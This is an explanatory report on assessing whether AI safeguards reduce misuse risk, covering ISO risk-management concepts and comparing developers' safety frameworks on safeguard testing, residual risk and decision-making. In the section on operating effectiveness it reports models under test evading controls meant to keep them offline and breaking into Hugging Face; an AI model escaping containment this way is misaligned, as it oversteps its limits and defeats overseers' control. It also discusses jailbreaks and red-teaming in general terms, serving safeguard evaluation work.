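# Assessing whether safeguards reduce the risks of frontier AI models

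## What a control is and why risk analysis must ask whether it works

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write software, explain laboratory work and carry out long tasks. Most people use them harmlessly, but the same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers therefore restrict what users can get from the models, and they call these restrictions safeguards or mitigations. A developer's case for releasing a model with dangerous abilities includes a claim about what the model could do without safeguards and a claim about how much the safeguards reduce that danger. Assessing the safeguards means testing the second claim.

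The term "control" comes from risk management, the practice of finding out what could go wrong and keeping it within bounds. The International Organization for Standardization's general standard, *Risk management — Guidelines* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". Locks, inspection rotas and company rules all qualify, and so do AI safeguards, which are controls that an AI developer applies to a model or its deployment. This sense of "control" differs from "AI control", the research field that looks for ways to stop a misbehaving model from doing damage. A measure can be a control even if it doesn't work. According to a note under the ISO definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO's 2022 revision of its vocabulary, ISO 31073, strengthened "may not always" to "do not always", as shown in the Bureau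 of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022).

"Risk" has more than one meaning. ISO 31000 uses it for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Safety engineers use it for harm, defined by the probability and severity of an injury or loss. The AI risk standard ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), notes that this difference often confuses people. The safety engineers' meaning is the one that matters for the misuse of AI models.

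### Where controls enter the process

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, and puts treatment after them. In a warehouse with a sprinkler system, identification means finding and describing what could go wrong, such as a charger overheating and setting fire to the pallets beside it. Analysis means working out how likely such a fire is and how much it would destroy, which together give the level of risk. In evaluation, the owner compares that level with criteria set beforehand, such as the loss the firm is prepared to bear. If the level is too high, the owner treats the risk by moving the chargers, thinning out the pallets or adding more sprinklers.

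An analysis of fire risk should cover the sprinklers already installed. ISO (2018) lists "the effectiveness of existing controls" among the factors an analyst should consider, along with the likelihood of events and the size of their consequences. An analyst can't estimate how much a fire would destroy without assuming something about the sprinklers, whether or not the assumption is stated. ISO therefore wants analysts to document their assumptions and the limits of their techniques, and to report both to decision-makers.

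The question of whether a control works comes up again at risk treatment, which ISO describes as a loop: choose a measure, put it in place, assess whether it works, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and do more if it is not. ISO warns that even a carefully designed treatment may fail to achieve its aim and can create new risks. Once in place, the measure becomes an existing control in the next round of analysis. A developer that adds a filter before launch therefore has to ask whether the filter works at that point and again whenever it reassesses the model.

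ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a literature review structured along the lines of these standards, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) discuss controls under risk identification, the step before risk analysis. They write that the standards require assessors not only to list the controls but also to consider how effectively they operate and the possibility that they fail. It matters little which step includes this task. In the New Zealand government's guidance for information systems, *List the existing controls for each risk* (Digital.govt.nz), a system's owner and the experts who know it first list its controls in a workshop, then consider any evidence of how well they work. That order makes sense for an AI model too.

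### Design, operation and the risk that remains

Risk before safeguards, which practitioners also call inherent risk, is the risk that something would pose if nothing restrained it. For the warehouse, that is the risk of fire with no sprinklers. ISO 31073 has no entry for inherent risk, but it defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", with a note that this can contain risk nobody has identified. For an AI model, residual risk is the risk that remains given how well the safeguards work in practice, which may be less well than the developer planned.

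How far a control closes the gap between these two levels depends on its design and its operation. Design effectiveness is whether the control would reduce the risk if it ran as intended. Operating effectiveness is whether it does run as intended, all the time and everywhere it should. For example, a sprinkler system that delivers too little water for the goods in the building has a design failure, which maintenance cannot fix. If the system has plenty of water but a contractor closed a valve and forgot to reopen it, the failure is in operation, and the drawings would not show it. Auditors of company accounts make the same distinction. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting*, a handbook for auditors and their clients, covers flaws "in design or operation".

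Both kinds of failure can occur in AI safeguards. A filter trained on the wrong kind of request has a design problem. If engineers never connect a good filter to one of the company's products, that is an operating problem, and a laboratory test of the filter will not reveal it. ISO 31000 makes operating problems a matter for the top of an organisation, because boards and other oversight bodies often have to ensure that the systems for managing risk are "implemented and operating effectively".

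### What AI safeguards do

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further, on demonstrations and on feedback from people or other AI systems, so that it declines requests for dangerous help. A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that reads users' requests, the main model's answers or both, and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Access limits determine who can use a model and how. For example, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, open it only to customers it has vetted, or ban an account. A flag does not itself prevent harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat monitoring mainly as a means of detection, whose value depends on whether an alarm leads to a suitable response in time.

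According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO and its sister body IEC rank protective measures in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide for people who write standards. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and last information for use, such as warning labels. Safe design ranks highest because it tends to stay safe, whereas even a good guard can break or be removed, and people ignore labels. Moving the batteries out of the warehouse would therefore rank above installing sprinklers.

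The nearest AI counterpart to safe design is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Ziosi and colleagues see emerging evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge, although filtering the data is costly and prone to error. Refusal training and filters mostly leave the knowledge in the model and make it harder to access. In that respect they resemble guards, which are the measures that most need checking after installation.

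### Why a capability test gives no level of risk

Developers test what a model can do, such as whether it finds flaws in software or answers expert questions about pathogens. A high score is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure the level of risk.

Suppose two models, A and B, get the same score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse each one (all figures in this example are invented). Model A's safeguards stop 990 of the attempts and model B's stop 500, so 10 succeed with model A and 500 with model B. If each success is equally harmful, model B poses fifty times the risk of model A, even though their test scores are the same.

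If R is the risk before safeguards and e is the share of that risk the safeguards remove, the residual risk is R × (1 − e). A capability test helps to estimate R but not e, which has to be estimated from evidence about the safeguards.

The same formula shows what happens when a developer credits a safeguard without evidence. If the developer assumes that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts when they really stop 95%, it will expect 10 successes a year when there will be 50, so its estimate will be a fifth of the true number. If it assumes 54% when the true figure is 50%, also an overstatement of four percentage points, it will expect 460 successes instead of 500, which is only 8% too low. The estimate depends on the share of attempts that get through, so the stronger the claim for a safeguard, the more accurate the evidence has to be. Real cases are more complicated, since attempts differ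 in how dangerous they are and a determined person tries more than once.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) build this point into a procedure. They pair every "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a set of tasks, with a "key control indicator", a measurable sign of how well the mitigations work. If a model reaches a given level on the risk indicator, the mitigations must reach a matching level on the control indicator. Setting any two of the risk level, the control level and the amount of risk people will tolerate determines the third. Safeguards that were good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for a more capable one, even if they work as well as before. The scheme depends on a risk model good enough to determine which levels match and on a control indicator that tracks real effectiveness, which is harder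 to take for granted.

Ziosi and colleagues likewise say that capability tests "alone cannot express risk". They add that even when evaluators run the tests properly, there is little guidance on how to feed the results into a wider model of the risk.

### Why the question is harder for frontier AI

In older industries, an assessor can often look up how well a control works. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident with fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break it down into smaller failures, and they know from decades of operating records how often a pump or valve fails. Campos and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Such a limit is useful only if assessors can estimate how reliable the parts are. Many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record of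 real-world use. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence for their effectiveness "severely limited" and conclude that assessors often cannot document these safeguards with the confidence usual elsewhere.

Misuse also involves an opponent. An arsonist who knows the building can start a fire in the aisle with the closed valve. People who want dangerous help from a model similarly learn from failed attempts and change their approach, so a safeguard's success rate against last month's attempts may not hold next month. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition, reported in 2025, that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models then in use from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This shows that determined people could find ways past the safeguards of several leading developers. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out unsuccessful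 attempts, and it doesn't show that any of the attacks would have led to serious harm. Testing before release gives only partial reassurance, because adversarial tests regularly miss weaknesses that are found after release.

The worst outcomes are also rare, so nobody can judge a safeguard against biological weapons by counting attacks, the way a shop can judge its locks by counting burglaries. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2% without a certain safeguard and 1% with it, the probability of three years without a catastrophe would be about 94% without the safeguard and 97% with it. Three such years would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard halves the risk. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events with severe consequences are difficult to quantify, and advises analysts to combine several techniques. One is asking experts for their estimates, though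 Ziosi and colleagues find that researchers have hardly explored how much this can contribute to an assessment of frontier AI. Databases of AI incidents are a weak substitute for an operating history, because many rely on voluntary reports and lean towards cases that drew public attention.

An assessor's findings go out of date quickly. ISO/IEC consider continual review especially important for AI because the systems keep changing. A sprinkler inspection stays valid until someone alters the building or the pipes, but a developer may replace its model within months, and users find new things to do with it in the meantime.

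All this leaves the field without an agreed method. Ziosi and 28 co-authors, led from the University of Oxford, sort the unsolved problems of frontier AI risk management into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. They class as a lack of consensus the problem of how to characterise the operating effectiveness of controls when many have no sustained record of use. They give the same label to the problem of whether developers can rely on methods for removing knowledge from a trained model to last. The classification is their own judgement, and they do not present the list as complete. The label matters because if the trouble were a failure to apply known methods, a regulator or a board could simply insist on them. Where experts have not agreed on what good evidence looks like,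 each developer has to decide what to accept, and developers' published safety frameworks differ widely in what they require.

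## How developers' safety frameworks treat the effectiveness of safeguards

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and managing the most severe risks from their models. A framework typically sets thresholds of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a science student make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Developers have tended to be more precise about measuring abilities than about measuring safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the common elements it lists is an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities, but it lists no equivalent for testing safeguards.

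Frameworks differ on five questions: whether the developer must test its safeguards, against what kind of attacker, whether it estimates the risk that remains, what standard counts as enough, and who decides. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025 version) sets out the company's own approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are based on their 2025 frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared 2025 frameworks from all five companies with international risk management standards.

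| Developer and text | Must it test its safeguards? | Against whom? | Does it estimate the remaining risk? | What counts as enough? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Yes, with red-teaming and bug bounties | Small teams up to states, depending on what the model can do | Yes, in Risk Reports every three to six months | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
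| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes, in a Safeguards Report | Users who try to cause severe harm | Yes, in the Safeguards Report | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes, as part of a safety case | People who would misuse the dangerous ability | Indirectly, through the safety case | A safety case that the company judges adequate | An internal governance body |
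| Meta (2025) | Yes, including by red-teaming | The actors in its threat scenarios | Yes, before release | Risk within the threshold for release | A leadership team |
| Microsoft (2025) | Yes, by repeating its assessment after mitigation | People who would misuse the abilities it tracks | Yes, by comparing risk before and after mitigation | Low or medium risk, with benefits that outweigh what remains | Executive Officers |

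### Testing, and against whom

Developers usually test a safeguard by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to defeat it so that the developer can find its weaknesses before attackers do. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required any system open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming if the model had reached certain levels of dangerous ability. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, the company accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring.

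In version 3.4, Anthropic relies on a minimum level of protection instead. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to "maintain or improve" a package it calls the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. The package includes filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, red-teaming, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block). Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection doesn't get weaker, but this standard compares new filters with old ones rather than with what the new model can do.

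A red-teaming result means little unless the reader knows which attackers the testers represented. Anthropic is unusually specific about this. For a model that helps people who have basic training, the attackers are individuals and relatively small teams. For a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, they include well-resourced teams, for example those with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic adds the developer's own employees, including its chief executive, and teams backed by the most powerful states.

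Anthropic's own commitments do not increase in line with these attackers' resources. For the small teams, it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry, though it gives no guarantee. For the well-resourced teams, it recommends that even they should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It plans to extend protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to share policy recommendations with governments, but it doesn't say that it expects these steps to be enough to meet that recommendation.

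Developers also have to find testers as capable as the attackers they worry about. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a record of its published safety goals, Anthropic acknowledges that it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounties and other methods can simulate. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of all its bounty participants. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Outperforming several hundred outsiders is a more demanding standard for testing, but it doesn't establish that the system can match the abilities of a state attacker.

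OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, OpenAI handles a model in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. It uses different safeguards at each stage, and a model moves on only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. Before OpenAI releases its most advanced models, an internal system of automated attacks rechecks their robustness, and outside parties test the most capable ones. Staff also get the same configuration of filters against biological and cyber misuse as the public, so their use can reveal faults before outsiders encounter them.

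A framework must also address safeguards that would work but aren't running. Anthropic promises to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports, or else to track and report noteworthy departures from them. Its next report must cover even temporary departures and how they affected the level of risk. This is one of the few provisions in any framework that directly address operating effectiveness.

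In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback, on all models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Staff halt the process if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The incident involved misbehaving models rather than people misusing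 them, but misuse filters can also fail if a developer does not run them on a model that needs them.

### Whether developers estimate the risk that remains

Anthropic's framework has the most explicit provisions on residual risk. In each Risk Report, the company must describe the safeguards on every model in scope "along with discussion of their effectiveness". For each threat, it must analyse "remaining absolute risk", its term for residual risk. "Absolute" means that the company may not discount a risk because other developers' models already pose it. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total, and to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks.

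When Anthropic announced these reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy itself calls only for reasoning and conclusions, and does not prescribe a method or require a number. The reports are published on a set schedule rather than with each model release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

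Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft assesses a model's dangerous abilities before and after applying mitigations, then uses both ratings in deciding whether to deploy it. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, calls for evaluation both before and after mitigation, and that few developers did this. Evaluating at both points separates the choice of safeguards from the decision about whether the model is then safe enough to release, which are easily confused.

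The value of a post-mitigation rating depends on who tests the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions before mitigation and 5 afterwards, but still answers 60 when a skilled red team asks them. An assessor who only repeats the original test will conclude that the safeguards removed almost all of the danger, although they removed only a quarter of it against a skilled attacker. A post-mitigation assessment therefore needs to include skilled attackers, because otherwise it mainly measures how the model responds to people who accept a refusal.

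Meta's 2025 framework provided for an assessment of residual risk after mitigation, to inform the decision on release. It also tied its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops models, breaks a risk down into attributes and scores its controls by their effect on those attributes. In principle this shows what a safeguard contributes, since one that makes harm rarer changes a different attribute from one that makes harm easier to detect. The score still depends on the quality of the evidence that the safeguard has its claimed effect.

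OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* introduced the Safeguards Report for models with dangerous abilities. The report pairs each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, and covers how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a second set of procedures. OpenAI says that the two documents overlap and together describe its practices. The *Preparedness Framework* may go beyond what the law requires and, unlike the newer framework, does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The two frameworks can also define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI's treatment of remaining risk may involve two definitions.

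Anthropic's Risk Reports now routinely assess what risk remains once safeguards are in place, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had some provision for doing so in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, objects that developers' frameworks don't address this remaining risk, which is no longer accurate. A narrower objection still holds, because none of these developers commits to a maximum likelihood of catastrophe, as aviation regulators do. In 2025, Ziosi and colleagues found that thresholds were mostly qualitative and that developers rarely linked them to how likely or how severe the harm would be. A company can therefore find that its remaining risk is high and still be free under its own framework to release the model.

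### What counts as enough

Anthropic's approach has changed the most. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company defined levels of capability and the mitigations each would require. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those mitigations in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its requirements for ASL-3 around outcomes instead of specific measures. It also introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, drawing on the idea of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the fixed levels and changed the security standard only slightly.

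Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this structure. Anthropic now considered a list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and instead stated what a developer should be able to argue. If a model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are hard to get around "reliably" and "sustainably". An occasional successful jailbreak would not necessarily defeat the argument, but a method that kept working might.

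The change makes sense because a developer can install every safeguard on a list and still find that they fail, whereas a developer who argues about outcomes has to address whether the safeguards work. The drawback is that people can disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers, but for now each company judges its own.

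The "strong argument" standard also differs from the old levels in that it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally. It commits itself only to maintaining its existing protections, publishing Risk Reports, and keeping a few promises that depend on its competitors. Anthropic describes the further goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

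Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI still does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches the higher Critical threshold, the same condition applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This rule is formally stricter than Anthropic's because it makes deployment depend on the safeguards, but the word "sufficiently" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

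In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company believed that much of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons for the company's new measures: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company kept using the old thresholds in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, so this was the first real use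 of the framework's strictest provisions.

OpenAI has since turned towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. When it published these guidelines, the company was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines concern training and misaligned models more than misuse, so they are not enough to determine how effective a misuse filter must be before release.

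By 2025, Google DeepMind's framework included safety cases. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff develop safeguards, test their robustness and argue in a safety case that the risk has been reduced enough. The model can go to general release only if an internal body finds the case adequate. The safety case resembles Anthropic's "strong argument", except that Google DeepMind requires it for its own releases.

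xAI chose a number instead. In its framework of August 2025, one condition for deployment was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anyone with the test set can check that figure, which nobody can do with "sufficiently minimized". What it means for risk is less obvious. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The company would also have to show that the queries resemble what a dangerous person would ask, and that a single answer is of little use.

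In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a joint framework in 2025 that sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The zones make the consequences of an assessment clear in advance. As with Meta's three outcomes, the hard part is deciding which zone a model with safeguards belongs in, because that depends on how much of the danger the assessor believes the safeguards remove.

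### Who decides

At all five companies in the table, people inside the company make the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Microsoft's 2025 framework assigns responsibility to the company's Executive Officers.

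ISO 31000 recommends placing responsibility with senior managers, because they set an organisation's priorities. The standard also separates managing risk from overseeing how it is managed. Ziosi and colleagues found that only some frameworks hinted at such oversight, and gave OpenAI's board committee as their example. The arrangement also depends on the staff who supply the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

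Outside reviewers have a growing but limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for reviews in other cases. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their review therefore need not come before the company's current decision, though it can embarrass the company or influence the next one. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

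### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues' comparison, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative in October 2025, found that some developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, considered how well their existing controls work, in line with ISO 31000. The researchers recommended requiring every developer to do so. They also called OpenAI a "rare example" of a company with an explicit plan for choosing safeguards and deciding whether they are sufficient.

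The other two companies may still have addressed the matter, because the researchers gave examples and did not score each framework. Elsewhere in the comparison, they credit Microsoft with evaluating risk before and after mitigation. The researchers also found that developers relied heavily on tests of their models without making clear how they translated the results into a level of risk or combined evidence from several methods. This more general weakness may matter more, because a company could measure its safeguards carefully and still have no stated way to use the measurement.

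SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 52%.

These percentages measure how closely a document matches SaferAI's criteria, and the weights are a matter of judgement. A score of 35% does not mean that a company's safeguards remove 35% of the risk. SaferAI's low scores also don't independently confirm the Oxford findings, since three of the Oxford comparison's authors, including Siméon Campos, work at SaferAI. A score based on a text can also miss what happens in practice. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy, it found that it had finished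 one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody could have found these lapses by reading the policy, though Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

Both assessments predate important changes to the frameworks. Anthropic has replaced the policy they examined with version 3, which has explicit provisions on residual risk but no longer makes the company's own releases depend on fixed levels of safeguards. OpenAI has added a second framework and begun to rewrite the first. The Oxford researchers used version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the company issued version 3 in September 2025. Meta published a successor to its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in 2026. The 2025 ratings are therefore not ratings of these companies' current frameworks.

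### Adjusting safeguards to what competitors do

Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if their competitors' are weaker. They reason that someone who wants dangerous help will go to whichever capable model gives it most readily. If one company's model already provides that help, strict safeguards on another's may burden its users while preventing little harm. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

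OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements in this situation. AI News summarised the conditions when OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must publicly disclose the adjustment. It must also ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

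Anthropic's policy accounts for competitors differently, through promises that apply only in certain circumstances. The two strictest apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

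Neither promise to delay covers the case that prompted the rewrite, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic can justify a release partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other systems already pose. If it does, it must describe in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. These requirements make the reasoning visible and give more people a veto, but they don't set a minimum level of safeguards.

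Critics of version 3.0 saw it as a retreat from binding commitments. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected that reaction in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and answered that the company had always been able to revise its policy. He points out that earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He is right that the old commitments were not unconditional, but a commitment that holds unless the company invokes an exception still differs from one that applies only in favourable circumstances.

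Competitor clauses are also hard to apply honestly. A developer has a commercial interest in concluding that its rivals' safeguards are poor, and it can usually see only what they publish or what it learns by testing their products. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. These clauses could also start a downward spiral. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weak, the industry norm falls, and a third company can then lower its own safeguards while staying above that norm. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase protects against this better than its promise to stay ahead of the norm, provided OpenAI can estimate that risk.

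None of these clauses requires a company to relax anything. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it might pause even where the policy does not require it to, and it promises to "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

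## Stating what the safeguards must achieve and listing them

Safety frameworks mostly leave developers to work out for themselves how to assess their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers them a procedure. The institute is a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. It published the principles in February 2025, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. The process has five steps:

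1. State the safeguard requirements: what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and under what assumptions.
2. Draw up a safeguards plan, which lists and describes the safeguards in the system that people will use.
3. Gather evidence of how well the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at launch.
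5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment justify the belief that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The institute also encourages developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

Before starting step 3, a developer has to say which attackers it wants to stop, even if it already has a red-team report. Suppose testers needed 30 hours to get past a filter. That could be ample protection against someone who gives up after an evening but very little against someone with three months to spend.

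### From a usage rule to a requirement

Developers already have usage policies, which forbid uses such as malicious cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute suggests rewording these rules from "users may not do this" to "the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do this", which moves the duty from the user to the developer. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's network, the developer has failed to meet the requirement, even though the user broke the usage rule.

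The reworded rule is still too broad to test. "Users" could include anyone from a curious teenager to a foreign intelligence service, and no developer can promise to stop them all. The institute therefore advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and state their assumptions.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the five steps to a hypothetical developer, with much narrower definitions. Its threat actor is a "novice", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A "misuse attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. The developer's overall claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a set threshold, which it could express in deaths or financial damage per year.

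A requirement for an invented model called Heron might read:

> Someone working alone, with no training in biology, less than $30,000 and three months to spend, cannot get useful answers from Heron to more than 5 of 100 questions that experts consider representative of the work of making a biological weapon. An answer is useful if it gives at least half the help Heron would give without safeguards. The requirement assumes the person has neither a copy of Heron nor an exemption from its filters.

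This requirement specifies the harm, the actor, the actor's resources and the assumptions. The idea of grading answers against those of the unprotected model comes from Clymer and colleagues, who use a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The cut-offs are all choices. For example, the requirement doesn't cover two friends with $50,000 between them. The same safeguards might well stop them, but the developer would not have shown it.

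### Why the requirement has to state an outcome

An engineer can confirm the requirement "filters are deployed" by looking at how the system is set up, but this gives no reason to think the risk is any lower, because the requirement would be met even if the filters caught nothing. The requirement "a novice cannot get sustained help with this pathway" could prove false when testers with a novice's resources or better try to get that help, and their results bear directly on how much of the risk the safeguards remove.

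An outcome requirement also lets the developer replace a filter with something better without rewriting its goal. But it doesn't specify what engineers should switch on, so statements such as "the filter runs on all traffic" still belong in the safeguards plan, where they serve as a check on operating effectiveness.

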